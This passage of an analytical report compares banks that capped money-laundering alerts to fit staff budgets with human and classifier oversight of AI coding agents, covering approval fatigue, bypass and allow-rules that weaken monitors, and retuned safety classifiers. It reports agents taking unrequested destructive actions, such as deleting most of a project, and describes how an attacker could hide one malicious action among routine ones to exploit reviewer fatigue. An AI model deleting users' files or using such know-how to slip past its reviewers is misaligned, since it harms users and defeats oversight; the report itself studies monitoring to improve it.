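The head of the anti-money-laundering program used the 2009 results to ask the chief compliance officer for more staff. In a memo, the program head projected 47% more SARs and 123% more law enforcement inquiries than in 2007, with 15.6% more staff. The program head also warned that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead the bank to investigate more alerts. The chief compliance officer did not respond. After a second memo in April 2010, the bank hired two investigators.

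Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank had nobody to review the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The reason recorded in the committee's minutes was that most of the customers identified by the tests would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed then. The employee who had come up with this argument admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank stopped the tests mainly because they kept finding reportable activity that it lacked the resources to deal with. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out partly because the regulator might read them.

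That regulator was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its examiner had repeatedly warned managers against fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff. The managers did not tell the OCC that staffing determined the caps, even when examiners asked how the bank handled alerts. In 2013, staff prepared a presentation for the chief executive in which they listed the caps among the program's weaknesses and explained that the OCC had acted against other banks over similar problems. The former chief compliance officer, who still oversaw the program, deleted the references to the caps.

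A new head of the program ordered an end to the fixed number of alerts from the scoring tool, and in February 2013 the bank switched to a fixed risk-score threshold. But staff chose a threshold that would reproduce the old limit, so the tool kept producing about 500 alerts a month. The caps on the fixed rules stayed until 2014, when a new OCC examiner, who had once worked at the bank, found signs of them and began asking questions.

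### The look-back and the penalties

In October 2015 the bank agreed to an OCC order that required the look-back. The 2,121 late SARs covered transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of them, covering over $318 million in transactions, to the suppression of alerts. The bank probably missed many more, since each part of the look-back covered only about six months and the caps lasted for years.

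In February 2018, U.S. Bancorp agreed to forfeit $528 million, the OCC imposed a penalty of $75 million and FinCEN imposed one of $185 million. Some payments counted towards more than one of these, so the total was $613 million, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018). Part of this was for the bank's failure to report Tucker.

By then, U.S. Bank had spent more than $200 million to improve its program and had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts. If the earlier neglect had saved the bank $200 million, the expected cost of a $613 million penalty would have exceeded that saving only if the chance of being caught was above about one in three. The real saving is unknown, and this calculation ignores damage to the bank's reputation, but it suggests why a large fine after many years may not deter a bank from understaffing.

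Fining individuals may deter more than fining the bank, because a manager who economises on staff does not personally pay the bank's penalty. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. FinCEN's director, Kenneth Blanco, said subordinates and regulators had warned LaFontaine that capping alerts was "dangerous and ill-advised", according to the trade publication Banking Dive.

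### Wachovia's 300 alerts a month

U.S. Bank had a public warning eight years before its own penalties. In March 2010, FinCEN fined Wachovia $110 million, the agency's largest penalty up to then, partly for capping the number of alerts to suit the bank's available staff. The alerts concerned Wachovia's correspondent customers, which are foreign banks and money exchangers that use a US bank's accounts to move dollars.

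According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010), Wachovia routinely adjusted its system so that these customers produced about 300 alerts a month. They sent more than six million wire transfers a month, yet a supplementary system that checked only those wires sometimes produced as few as 80 alerts. FinCEN found little sign that the bank had ever analysed whether the number of alerts matched the risk. After Wachovia lifted the caps in April 2009, the number began to vary and at times exceeded 500.

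The number of alerts was also a poor measure of reviewers' workload. An alert covered 1,400 transactions on average and up to 30,000, so a reviewer could easily miss the suspicious ones.

Wachovia's staff were also under pressure to close alerts quickly. In 2008, one unit cleared a backlog of about 5,000 alerts on cash transactions without referring any for further review. When someone later re-examined 100 of them, 85 showed signs of suspicious activity. All 85 would have counted as false positives in a bank's ordinary statistics.

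After a voluntary look-back, Wachovia filed more than 4,300 SARs, many of them late. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### TD Bank's flat budget

Managers at TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, knew about the U.S. Bank case and still stopped testing their thresholds. The bank's Canadian parent group expected every department, including the anti-money-laundering department, to spend the same amount each year, a policy that managers called the "flat cost paradigm". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2024), the document that set out the criminal charges, the department spent less on the US program in 2021 than in 2018, while the US bank's profits rose by about 26%.

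According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), unreviewed alerts piled up from 2016 to 2019 because the bank had too few people to review them. The bank hired more in 2020, but by 2022 it had fewer staff than in 2020, while the number of alerts was still rising. The global head of anti-money laundering and the officer responsible for the US program both listed working within the flat budget as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments.

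The prosecutors do not describe a monthly cap like U.S. Bank's. TD's budget shaped its monitoring mainly through the changes that managers approved or refused:

- In 2016 and 2017, managers suspended work on stricter rules for high-risk customers, first for lack of resources and then partly because of the cost. The bank never introduced them.
- Executives accepted new thresholds for payments involving high-risk countries only if these would leave the number of false positives unchanged or lower it.
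- At a budget meeting in August 2019, executives postponed a project to develop new rules because it meant new data and "a lot of work effort".

The bank added no new rules between 2014 and late 2022 and removed at least nine over roughly the same period. Around 2011, it had switched off several other rules that looked for large cash transactions by businesses. It intended to recalibrate them, but they stayed off until late 2022. During that time, two money-laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions that these rules might have flagged.

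TD had effectively stopped testing below its alert thresholds by the start of 2018, because of limited resources and competing priorities. After the U.S. Bank settlement that February, a senior TD compliance official nevertheless assured an internal committee that TD tested below the threshold of every rule, and said that U.S. Bank had ignored or discontinued such tests. From 2018 to 2022, TD tested the threshold of only one of its roughly 40 rules.

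The bank's largest gap came from leaving transactions out of its automated monitoring, and had little to do with thresholds. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the monitoring did not cover 92% of the bank's transactions, worth about $18.3 trillion. These included most checks and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries payments such as payroll. The bank had chosen to leave them out by about 2011, and the prosecutors do not say that it did so to save money. But in 2012, 2019 and 2020, managers turned down employees' proposals to close the gap.

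TD pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a total of $3.1 billion (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) bars TD's US bank from growing beyond its September 2024 size until it has complied with the order. It also requires the bank's board to certify, before paying a dividend, that the repair work has enough staff and money.

### From a staff budget to a threshold

U.S. Bank and Wachovia set their alert thresholds to match the number of alerts their investigators could review, and the budget determined how many investigators they had. If a bank with a million accounts allows 500 alerts a month, it reviews the riskiest 0.05%. If it grows to two million accounts with the same mix of customers and keeps the same limit, it reviews only the riskiest 0.025%. An account that would have produced an alert before the growth may no longer do so, even though nobody has judged it less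 suspicious. A sudden increase in crime would have the same effect, because the new suspicious accounts would push others below the cut-off.

Banks then have reasons to avoid below-threshold tests. If a test finds nothing, the bank has used scarce staff hours for no visible benefit. If it finds suspicious activity, the bank has to report it, needs more investigators, and has created written evidence that its threshold is too high. U.S. Bank stopped its tests because of what they found. TD Bank seems to have stopped because managers had assigned the necessary money and staff elsewhere. Either way, a bank that stops testing no longer learns how much suspicious activity falls below its threshold.

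These cases don't show how common the practice is, because regulators publish such details only about banks they have penalised. The accounts also come from the government. U.S. Bancorp accepted the facts in its criminal settlement, but TD admitted only the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings. Still, three of the largest US banks let staffing or budgets limit their monitoring for years, and at two of them managers knew that regulators had already acted against another bank for similar failings.

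### When fewer alerts are better

Banks do need to remove useless alerts, and keeping them can also cause staff to miss crime. A consultant told TD Bank in 2019 that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff could not focus on high-risk customers. TD applied the same dollar thresholds for alerts to a Fortune 500 company as to a one-person business. A higher threshold for the large company would have removed false positives, and a lower one for the small business might have caught more crime.

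U.S. Bank also had a reasonable argument for cutting the alerts from its scoring tool. In internal memos, it usually argued that investigators should concentrate on the fixed rules, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. The consultant's figures partly support this. If the bank had kept the scoring tool's limit at 1,000 alerts a month from April 2006 to December 2008, instead of reducing it to 500, it would have filed an estimated 561 more SARs. It would have reviewed at most 16,500 more alerts, so at least 3.4% of them would have led to a SAR. This is close to the average at large banks but far below the rates in the tests of the fixed rules. Moving investigators from the scoring tool to the rules was therefore sensible. But the bank also capped alerts from the rules, its most productive source, even though it had evidence that activity just below those caps was worth reviewing.

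The OCC's *Consent Order* (2010) against Wachovia required the bank to base its software settings on a documented analysis of risk and not on "staffing constraints". Taken literally, this requirement is too strict, because investigators' time costs money and no bank can review everything. The cost of a review should affect the threshold, as it does in the cost rule for agent monitors above. But a bank should measure that cost by what it would pay to hire another investigator, not by how busy its current ones are.

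Reviewing an alert costs about $42, by the estimate used earlier. If 36% of the items just below U.S. Bank's threshold warranted a SAR, each extra SAR would have cost about $117 in reviews. Items that lead to a SAR take longer than average to review, but even if each review cost ten times as much, an extra SAR would have cost about $1,170, only slightly more than the roughly $1,050 that large banks already spend on each one.

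## How people who approve agent actions stop checking them

When people have to approve too many agent actions one at a time, they gradually stop reading the prompts carefully, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Clicking "approve" takes a second, so no backlog forms, and the log still contains a human decision for every action. By contrast, when a bank has too few investigators, unreviewed alerts pile up, and managers and regulators can count them.

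Research from 2026 suggests that people approve most of the harmful actions they are shown during routine work, and fatigue is only one reason. This matters for any monitor that escalates decisions to a person.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, noting that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

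However, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Even if 1 in 100 of the prompted actions were harmful, a perfect reviewer who objected only to those would approve 99%. Most of the 3% that users reject are probably harmless but unwanted commands. Plans are also a poor comparison, since users may have preferences about many choices in a plan but hardly any in a command to run the tests. Better agents, as well as less careful users, could explain the rise from 93% to 97%.

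Experienced users may also be supervising differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its products. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to approve fewer steps and watch for signs of trouble instead. This works when an agent goes off course slowly, but not when a single command deletes a database.

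To find out whether people are careful, someone has to show them harmful actions and count how many they stop.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested whether people check the agent actions they approve, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study, and they worked with an agent in an environment built for the test. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

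The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier refused would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. That may still be true, but a person would have to catch about 89% of the dangerous commands to match the classifier on this test.

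The test has several weaknesses. Anthropic ran it while preparing to make the classifier its default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed a study would not let them do real damage. Anthropic's chart labels them "paid developers" while the article describes them as professional testers, so it is unclear how many write software for a living. An engineer working on a live database would probably read the prompts more carefully.

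The drop from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts in a session may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, testers were already missing five out of six dangerous commands before they had time to get tired.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the test's result, but users had chosen their own mode and a language model graded the harm. The gap could also be due to the systems flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode, even if the two modes were equally safe.

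People do much better when they know they are looking for threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in real work, and players lost points for mistakes. The players and commands differed from those in Anthropic's test, so the results aren't directly comparable. But the two results together suggest that many people can recognise a dangerous command but miss it at work because they don't expect one.

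The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands. They blocked 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output, which a programmer can regenerate at any time. Only 21% of players both caught every threat and blocked at most one in five safe commands.

### Prompts that reveal too little

Players missed the threat in `npm run analyze` most often, approving the command 65% of the time. The command runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. In the game, the script sent data to an outside server, and the agent's log displayed the script's contents just above the prompt. Players missed obviously destructive commands only 12% of the time.

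*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. These are reports of damage, so they don't show how often such prompts lead to harm.

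A rested reviewer would have the same difficulty with an uninformative prompt. Fewer prompts would help only if the reviewer used the extra time to open the script. Otherwise the prompt has to describe what the command will do, as the Caper monitor discussed above does for a language model.

### Habit or earned trust

A reviewer who checks an agent's work less over time may have become careless or learned that the agent is usually right. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations using 11,429 reviews of agent-written code in public software projects, all by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

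The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Inline comments fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of the reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Yu and colleagues argue that this points to habit, because reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before.

Yu and colleagues also looked for other explanations for the rise in approval of agents' code. The pull requests did not get smaller, so the later ones were probably not much easier to review. The projects had not become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. When Yu and colleagues separated a reviewer's experience from the calendar date, experience predicted approval and the date hardly did. If better agents had been the main cause,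 the date should have mattered more.

Rising approvals and fewer comments are weaker evidence for habit than Yu and colleagues suggest. A reviewer who learns that an agent writes good code will also approve more of it over time. Good code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, so fewer comments don't necessarily mean less reading. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so their data can't show whether reviewers were acting out of habit or responding to good code. The reviewers also still approved well under half of what they saw, so most of them were not simply approving code without checking it.

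An experiment with known defects avoids this problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect, such as a mistake in an unusual case.

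Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They also spent about half as long on those tasks, averaging 5.8 minutes compared with 10.8.

Participants' alertness after a failure seemed to fade quickly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is what we would expect from habit, because one success is very little evidence that the next piece of code is correct. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty. The difference remained when Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but it needs to be tested in a larger study.

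In the same experiment, participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, they saw how their first solutions had done. This feedback may have helped them improve, though practice may explain some of the gain. People who approve agent actions rarely get such feedback. If they approve a harmful command and nothing visibly breaks, they have no reason to be more careful next time.

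In the longer term, reviewers may also lose the skill to judge an agent's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who delegate a task stop practising the skills they need to supervise it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Much of the evidence cited in the paper concerns other kinds of automation and AI use, not agents. But skill does matter for catching mistakes. In the experiment with silent defects, beginners fixed 17% of them and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

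### What reviewers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeats the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

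These figures probably understate the problem. People who missed a defect in the experiment above were usually confident that they hadn't, so the 48% who say they read carefully may read less carefully than they think. The survey also relied on volunteers, who may have had stronger views on permissions than other users.

About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it means they may approve a prompt about an ordinary-looking script without checking it closely.

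Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Some proposed permission systems rely on a user's past decisions to learn which actions to allow without asking. If the user made those decisions while tired or in a hurry, the system would learn to allow actions that the user never properly considered.

### Rules that users write in advance

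People might decide better if they set rules before the agent starts, when nothing is interrupting them. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven actions were necessary for the task, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge or reading private messages.

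One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model allowed eight necessary actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approved every action by hand | Model referred some actions | Wrote their own rules |
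|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Prompts about excessive actions that participants approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excessive actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Participants who set their own rules stopped the fewest excessive actions. After adjustment, their rate was 20 percentage points lower than with manual approval and 14.5 points lower than with the model, though the second difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was running. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at a prompt. For private data, "never" would have stopped every excessive action without blocking anything the task needed, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

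The rule-writers saw about 40% fewer prompts than the manual group but approved a larger share of the excessive actions, so approval fatigue doesn't explain this result. Writing rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. The comparison is also uneven, because the rule-writers saw prompts only for actions they had chosen to be asked about.

Not every approval was a mistake. Yan counted any action the task didn't call for as excessive, but a traveller may be glad of a $12 insurance policy. All 31 rule-writers who were asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes. The final outcomes also matched participants' earlier preferences about as often as in the group with the model. The result is therefore better evidence that people put off decisions than that writing rules makes them less safe.

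### When more questions let through more harm

If reviewers do get worse as prompts accumulate, a monitor that escalates more actions can stop fewer harmful ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this using 125 agent actions that the author had labeled by hand. Actions that reach the monitor's threshold go to a reviewer, whose reliability falls with the number of reviews. The chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action at review number n is:

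r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until the 65th, and then stays at 20%.

A high threshold lets harmful actions through because nobody reviews them. A low threshold sends the reviewer so many harmless actions that the harmful ones arrive when the reviewer is already tired. The best setting is in between:

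| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Harmful actions let through at that share | Harmful actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and says the result follows from this assumption. The percentages are specific to the test set. Two thirds of its actions were dangerous and many were designed to be hard to judge, so the percentages are not a recommendation to escalate 64% of a real agent's actions.

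An attacker could exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer had a capacity of 25 escalations. With a strict monitor that escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. With a monitor that escalated only 26%, the chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 routine actions.

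The model can also estimate the damage from a single mistaken escalation. Suppose a share b of the escalated actions is harmful, and the reviewer's chance of catching one falls from r₁ at the start of the day to r₂ at the end. A mistaken escalation at the start pushes every later review back by one place, so the reviewer is slightly more tired for each one. Across the day, this adds b(r₁ − r₂) missed harmful actions.

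A mistaken escalation also weakens the checks that come after it. If 1 in 100 escalated actions is harmful and reliability falls from 100% to 20%, as in Turan's model, each unnecessary prompt leads to 0.008 additional misses. With the decline that Anthropic measured, from 17% to 5%, the figure is 0.0012. At $5,000 per harmful action, the additional misses cost $40 or $6 per unnecessary prompt, so this cost can exceed the $5 assumed earlier for interrupting the user, which is added to it.

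The same calculation shows which actions a monitor should escalate. An extra prompt at the start of the day catches more harm than it causes the reviewer to miss in later prompts only if the action's chance of being harmful is above b(1 − r₂/r₁). This threshold is 80% of the average risk among escalated actions with Turan's curve, and 71% with Anthropic's figures. The two curves are very different, but both imply that a monitor should not escalate actions clearly less risky than those it usually escalates.

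These estimates assume that prompts cause the decline, which Anthropic's test doesn't prove, and that a break doesn't restore the reviewer's attention. They also leave out everything else that affects how carefully people check, such as the reason a prompt appears. People may pay more attention to a prompt that appears only after the monitor has refused several actions than to a routine one, because they can see that something has gone wrong. Claude Code asks for help this way after three refusals in a row, but none of these studies tested how well people respond.

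## How companies and users loosen the settings of agent monitors

A user who is tired of approving commands can change the settings to stop most of the prompts. Vendors also change settings for all their customers at once. There are four ways to loosen a monitor, and only the first affects the error rates measured by testing it.

| Way to loosen | Example | Effect on the monitor's test results |
|---|---|---|
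| Raise the threshold | A developer retrains a classifier to let more borderline requests through | Fewer false positives, probably more misses |
| Narrow what it checks | A company adds a folder to the sandbox | None |
| Add an exception | A user allows every command that begins with `python` | None |
| Switch it off | A user starts the agent with all checks bypassed | None |

The other three let harmful actions run without being checked by the monitor. If exceptions cover 30% of harmful actions and the monitor misses 17% of the rest, about 42% get through, although a test of the monitor alone would still show a miss rate of 17%.

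### What users allow

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. It considers these practically equivalent, because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether these percentages refer to all active users or only to those with a rule. If they refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had effectively removed the check on shell commands. If they refer only to users with a rule, about 24% of all active users had done so.

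OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts a second Codex agent in "YOLO" mode, where nothing checks its actions.

An exception can also be much broader than the decision that prompted it. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asks Codex to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt includes an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite many other files.

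Some users switch the checks off altogether. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. It also says that 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but that figure includes people who exempted only one harmless command. Bypassing the checks may have been sensible in some of the 25% of sessions, since Anthropic accepts it in an isolated environment, where an agent can do little damage.

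It is less certain that prompts cause people to loosen their settings. The study of 290 reports of file damage concludes that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to choose "always allow". It also describes sandboxes that block ordinary work and then prompt users to rerun each failed command outside, until the users disable them. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. But the study collected only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show whether people who see fewer prompts loosen their settings less often. Some users may also loosen them because they have come to trust the agent.

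### What companies allow

Companies write exceptions too, and these can be much narrower. OpenAI (2026) describes company-wide rules that let Codex run common read-only commands, such as listing pull requests, outside the sandbox. Each rule in its example comes with a written justification. Administrators also restrict staff to sandboxed modes, and staff can't override this restriction.

The same configuration narrows what the reviewer checks by automatically adding each engineer's main development folder to the area where Codex may write. This spares the engineer many requests, but an agent working on one project could then delete unsaved work in another without review. OpenAI uses its logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, and where the rollout "still needs tuning".

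Some customers change how the monitor judges actions. According to Vorwerck, teams working on core intellectual property at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, learned to edit the instructions of Claude Code's classifier to make it more or less permissive. This is much like moving a threshold. Some changes make the settings stricter. Garner's platform engineering manager instructed the classifier not to approve messages to other people, and engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright.

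### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic released auto mode to Team customers as a research preview in the week of March 23, 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as safer than bypassing all checks but still recommended using it in isolated environments. The engineering article from the same week said auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise bypass checks, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort.

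The mode reached the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, and was the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that from version 2.1.283, it is the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and cloud provider. That version was out by September 28, when Aleinikov (2026) described the change in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode. From version 2.1.302, unattended runs also start in manual mode unless their owner chooses otherwise.

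The August change affected a different group from the March release. It automatically moved only people who had never chosen a mode and were therefore approving actions by hand. People who had set a default kept it, including those who had chosen to bypass checks, although Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch.

Auto mode is stricter for some users because it ignores allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. A user who had allowed every Python command, for example, now has those commands checked. It may be looser for someone who had no such rules and read every permission prompt carefully.

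Anthropic gave commercial reasons for the change as well as safety results. It cited 25% more pull requests from business customers who use auto mode, and said the mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, running for hours. Vorwerck adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. OpenAI made a similar case for its own reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues say that manual approval has "large productivity costs".

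Claude Code also encourages users to switch to auto mode. When it asks a user in manual mode to approve a shell command, one of the answers is "Yes, and switch to auto mode", according to Anthropic. This option does not appear when the user's own rule required the prompt, because auto mode would show that prompt anyway.

### Classifiers retuned after complaints

The clearest public examples of a vendor changing a threshold involve safeguards built for a purpose other than monitoring agents. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers that detect dangerous biology and cybersecurity work. When one flags a request, a less capable model handles it instead. These classifiers block answers as well as actions, so a false positive may affect someone who only asked a question.

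Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In this report's terms, it lowered the threshold and accepted more false positives.

At launch, Fable 5's biology classifier blocked almost everything to do with biology, including questions about lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules, consulted experts and retrained it. Part of the reduction came from the classifier getting better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, and part probably came from a smaller safety margin. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so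 readers can't tell how much the update weakened protection.

Anthropic made the cybersecurity classifier stricter before loosening it. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model and trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

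Security workers complained that the safeguards interfered with their work. One told SecurityBrief that their team had seen a significantly higher false positive rate than the roughly 5% Anthropic had reported. Terms central to defensive work, such as CVEs (the standard identifiers for known vulnerabilities), often triggered the classifier. Anthropic tells users that their feedback helps guide its efforts to block fewer legitimate requests.

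In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* listed better safeguards among its responses to customer feedback and said Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop came from a policy change that allows the new model to look for software vulnerabilities. For example, if 30 of every 100 earlier interventions had stopped such searches, allowing them would leave 70, and the classifier would have to avoid only 30 of those (43%) to reach a 60% reduction. The reduction may also partly undo the tightening in June, since Anthropic compares the new safeguards only with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5".

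Complaints don't always lead to fewer blocks. Users objected that Fable 5 was restricting help with developing advanced AI models without telling them. Anthropic then made the restriction visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Fortune (2026) reported, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

A vendor can also loosen its safeguards for selected users only. Anthropic gives vetted security and life science professionals access to models with fewer restrictions. The blog post *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* reports that OpenAI has similar tiers for security work, and collects complaints about words like "token" and "secrets" triggering OpenAI's classifier. If vetting works, a vetted user's request is less likely to be malicious, so fewer such requests are risky enough to justify a block under the cost rule described earlier.

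### Whether fewer interruptions make agents safer

Both vendors argue that a monitor people keep switched on can protect them better than a stricter one they avoid. Trębacz and colleagues put this as "approval friction harms security". The argument is sound in principle, because a monitor's protection is the share of harmful actions it checks multiplied by the share of those it stops.

In Anthropic's test of its two-stage classifier on real cases, the fast filter alone caught 93.4% of harmful actions, and the filter and careful check together caught 83%. The looser two-stage design therefore protects users better if users turning off the stricter filter would leave more than 11% of the harmful actions it would have checked unchecked (83 / 93.4 ≈ 0.89). That seems quite possible, since the filter alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. But none of the figures above measure how many users abandon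 a monitor at a given false positive rate.

Auto mode interrupts people less than manual approval does, and in Anthropic's controlled test it also stopped far more of the dangerous commands, so it was better even for people who had kept their approval prompts on. This is a good argument for replacing prompts with a capable classifier, but it doesn't show that raising the classifier's threshold would make anyone safer.

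The default also reaches few of the people the argument is about, because most users who had set Claude Code to bypass checks had to choose auto mode themselves. Some users do choose it. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto who had wanted the speed of bypass mode without the danger and found auto mode "the better choice", but this is a customer story on the vendor's website. It would be more convincing if the share of sessions started in bypass mode fell well below 25% after August, but Anthropic's figure predates the change.

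A company can instead forbid its staff to switch the monitor off, as OpenAI does. This prevents the most direct form of evasion, but staff still have a reason to look for others. Engineers at Nuro hated approving prompts, but the company considered bypassing them too dangerous to allow. One engineer began building a substitute that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, then dropped it when auto mode became available. Without an approved alternative, a ban could lead staff to build many such monitors, some of them worse.

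### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also cites as evidence the flagged sessions mentioned earlier, in which serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). Harm counted as serious if it rated at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. One example is deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on.

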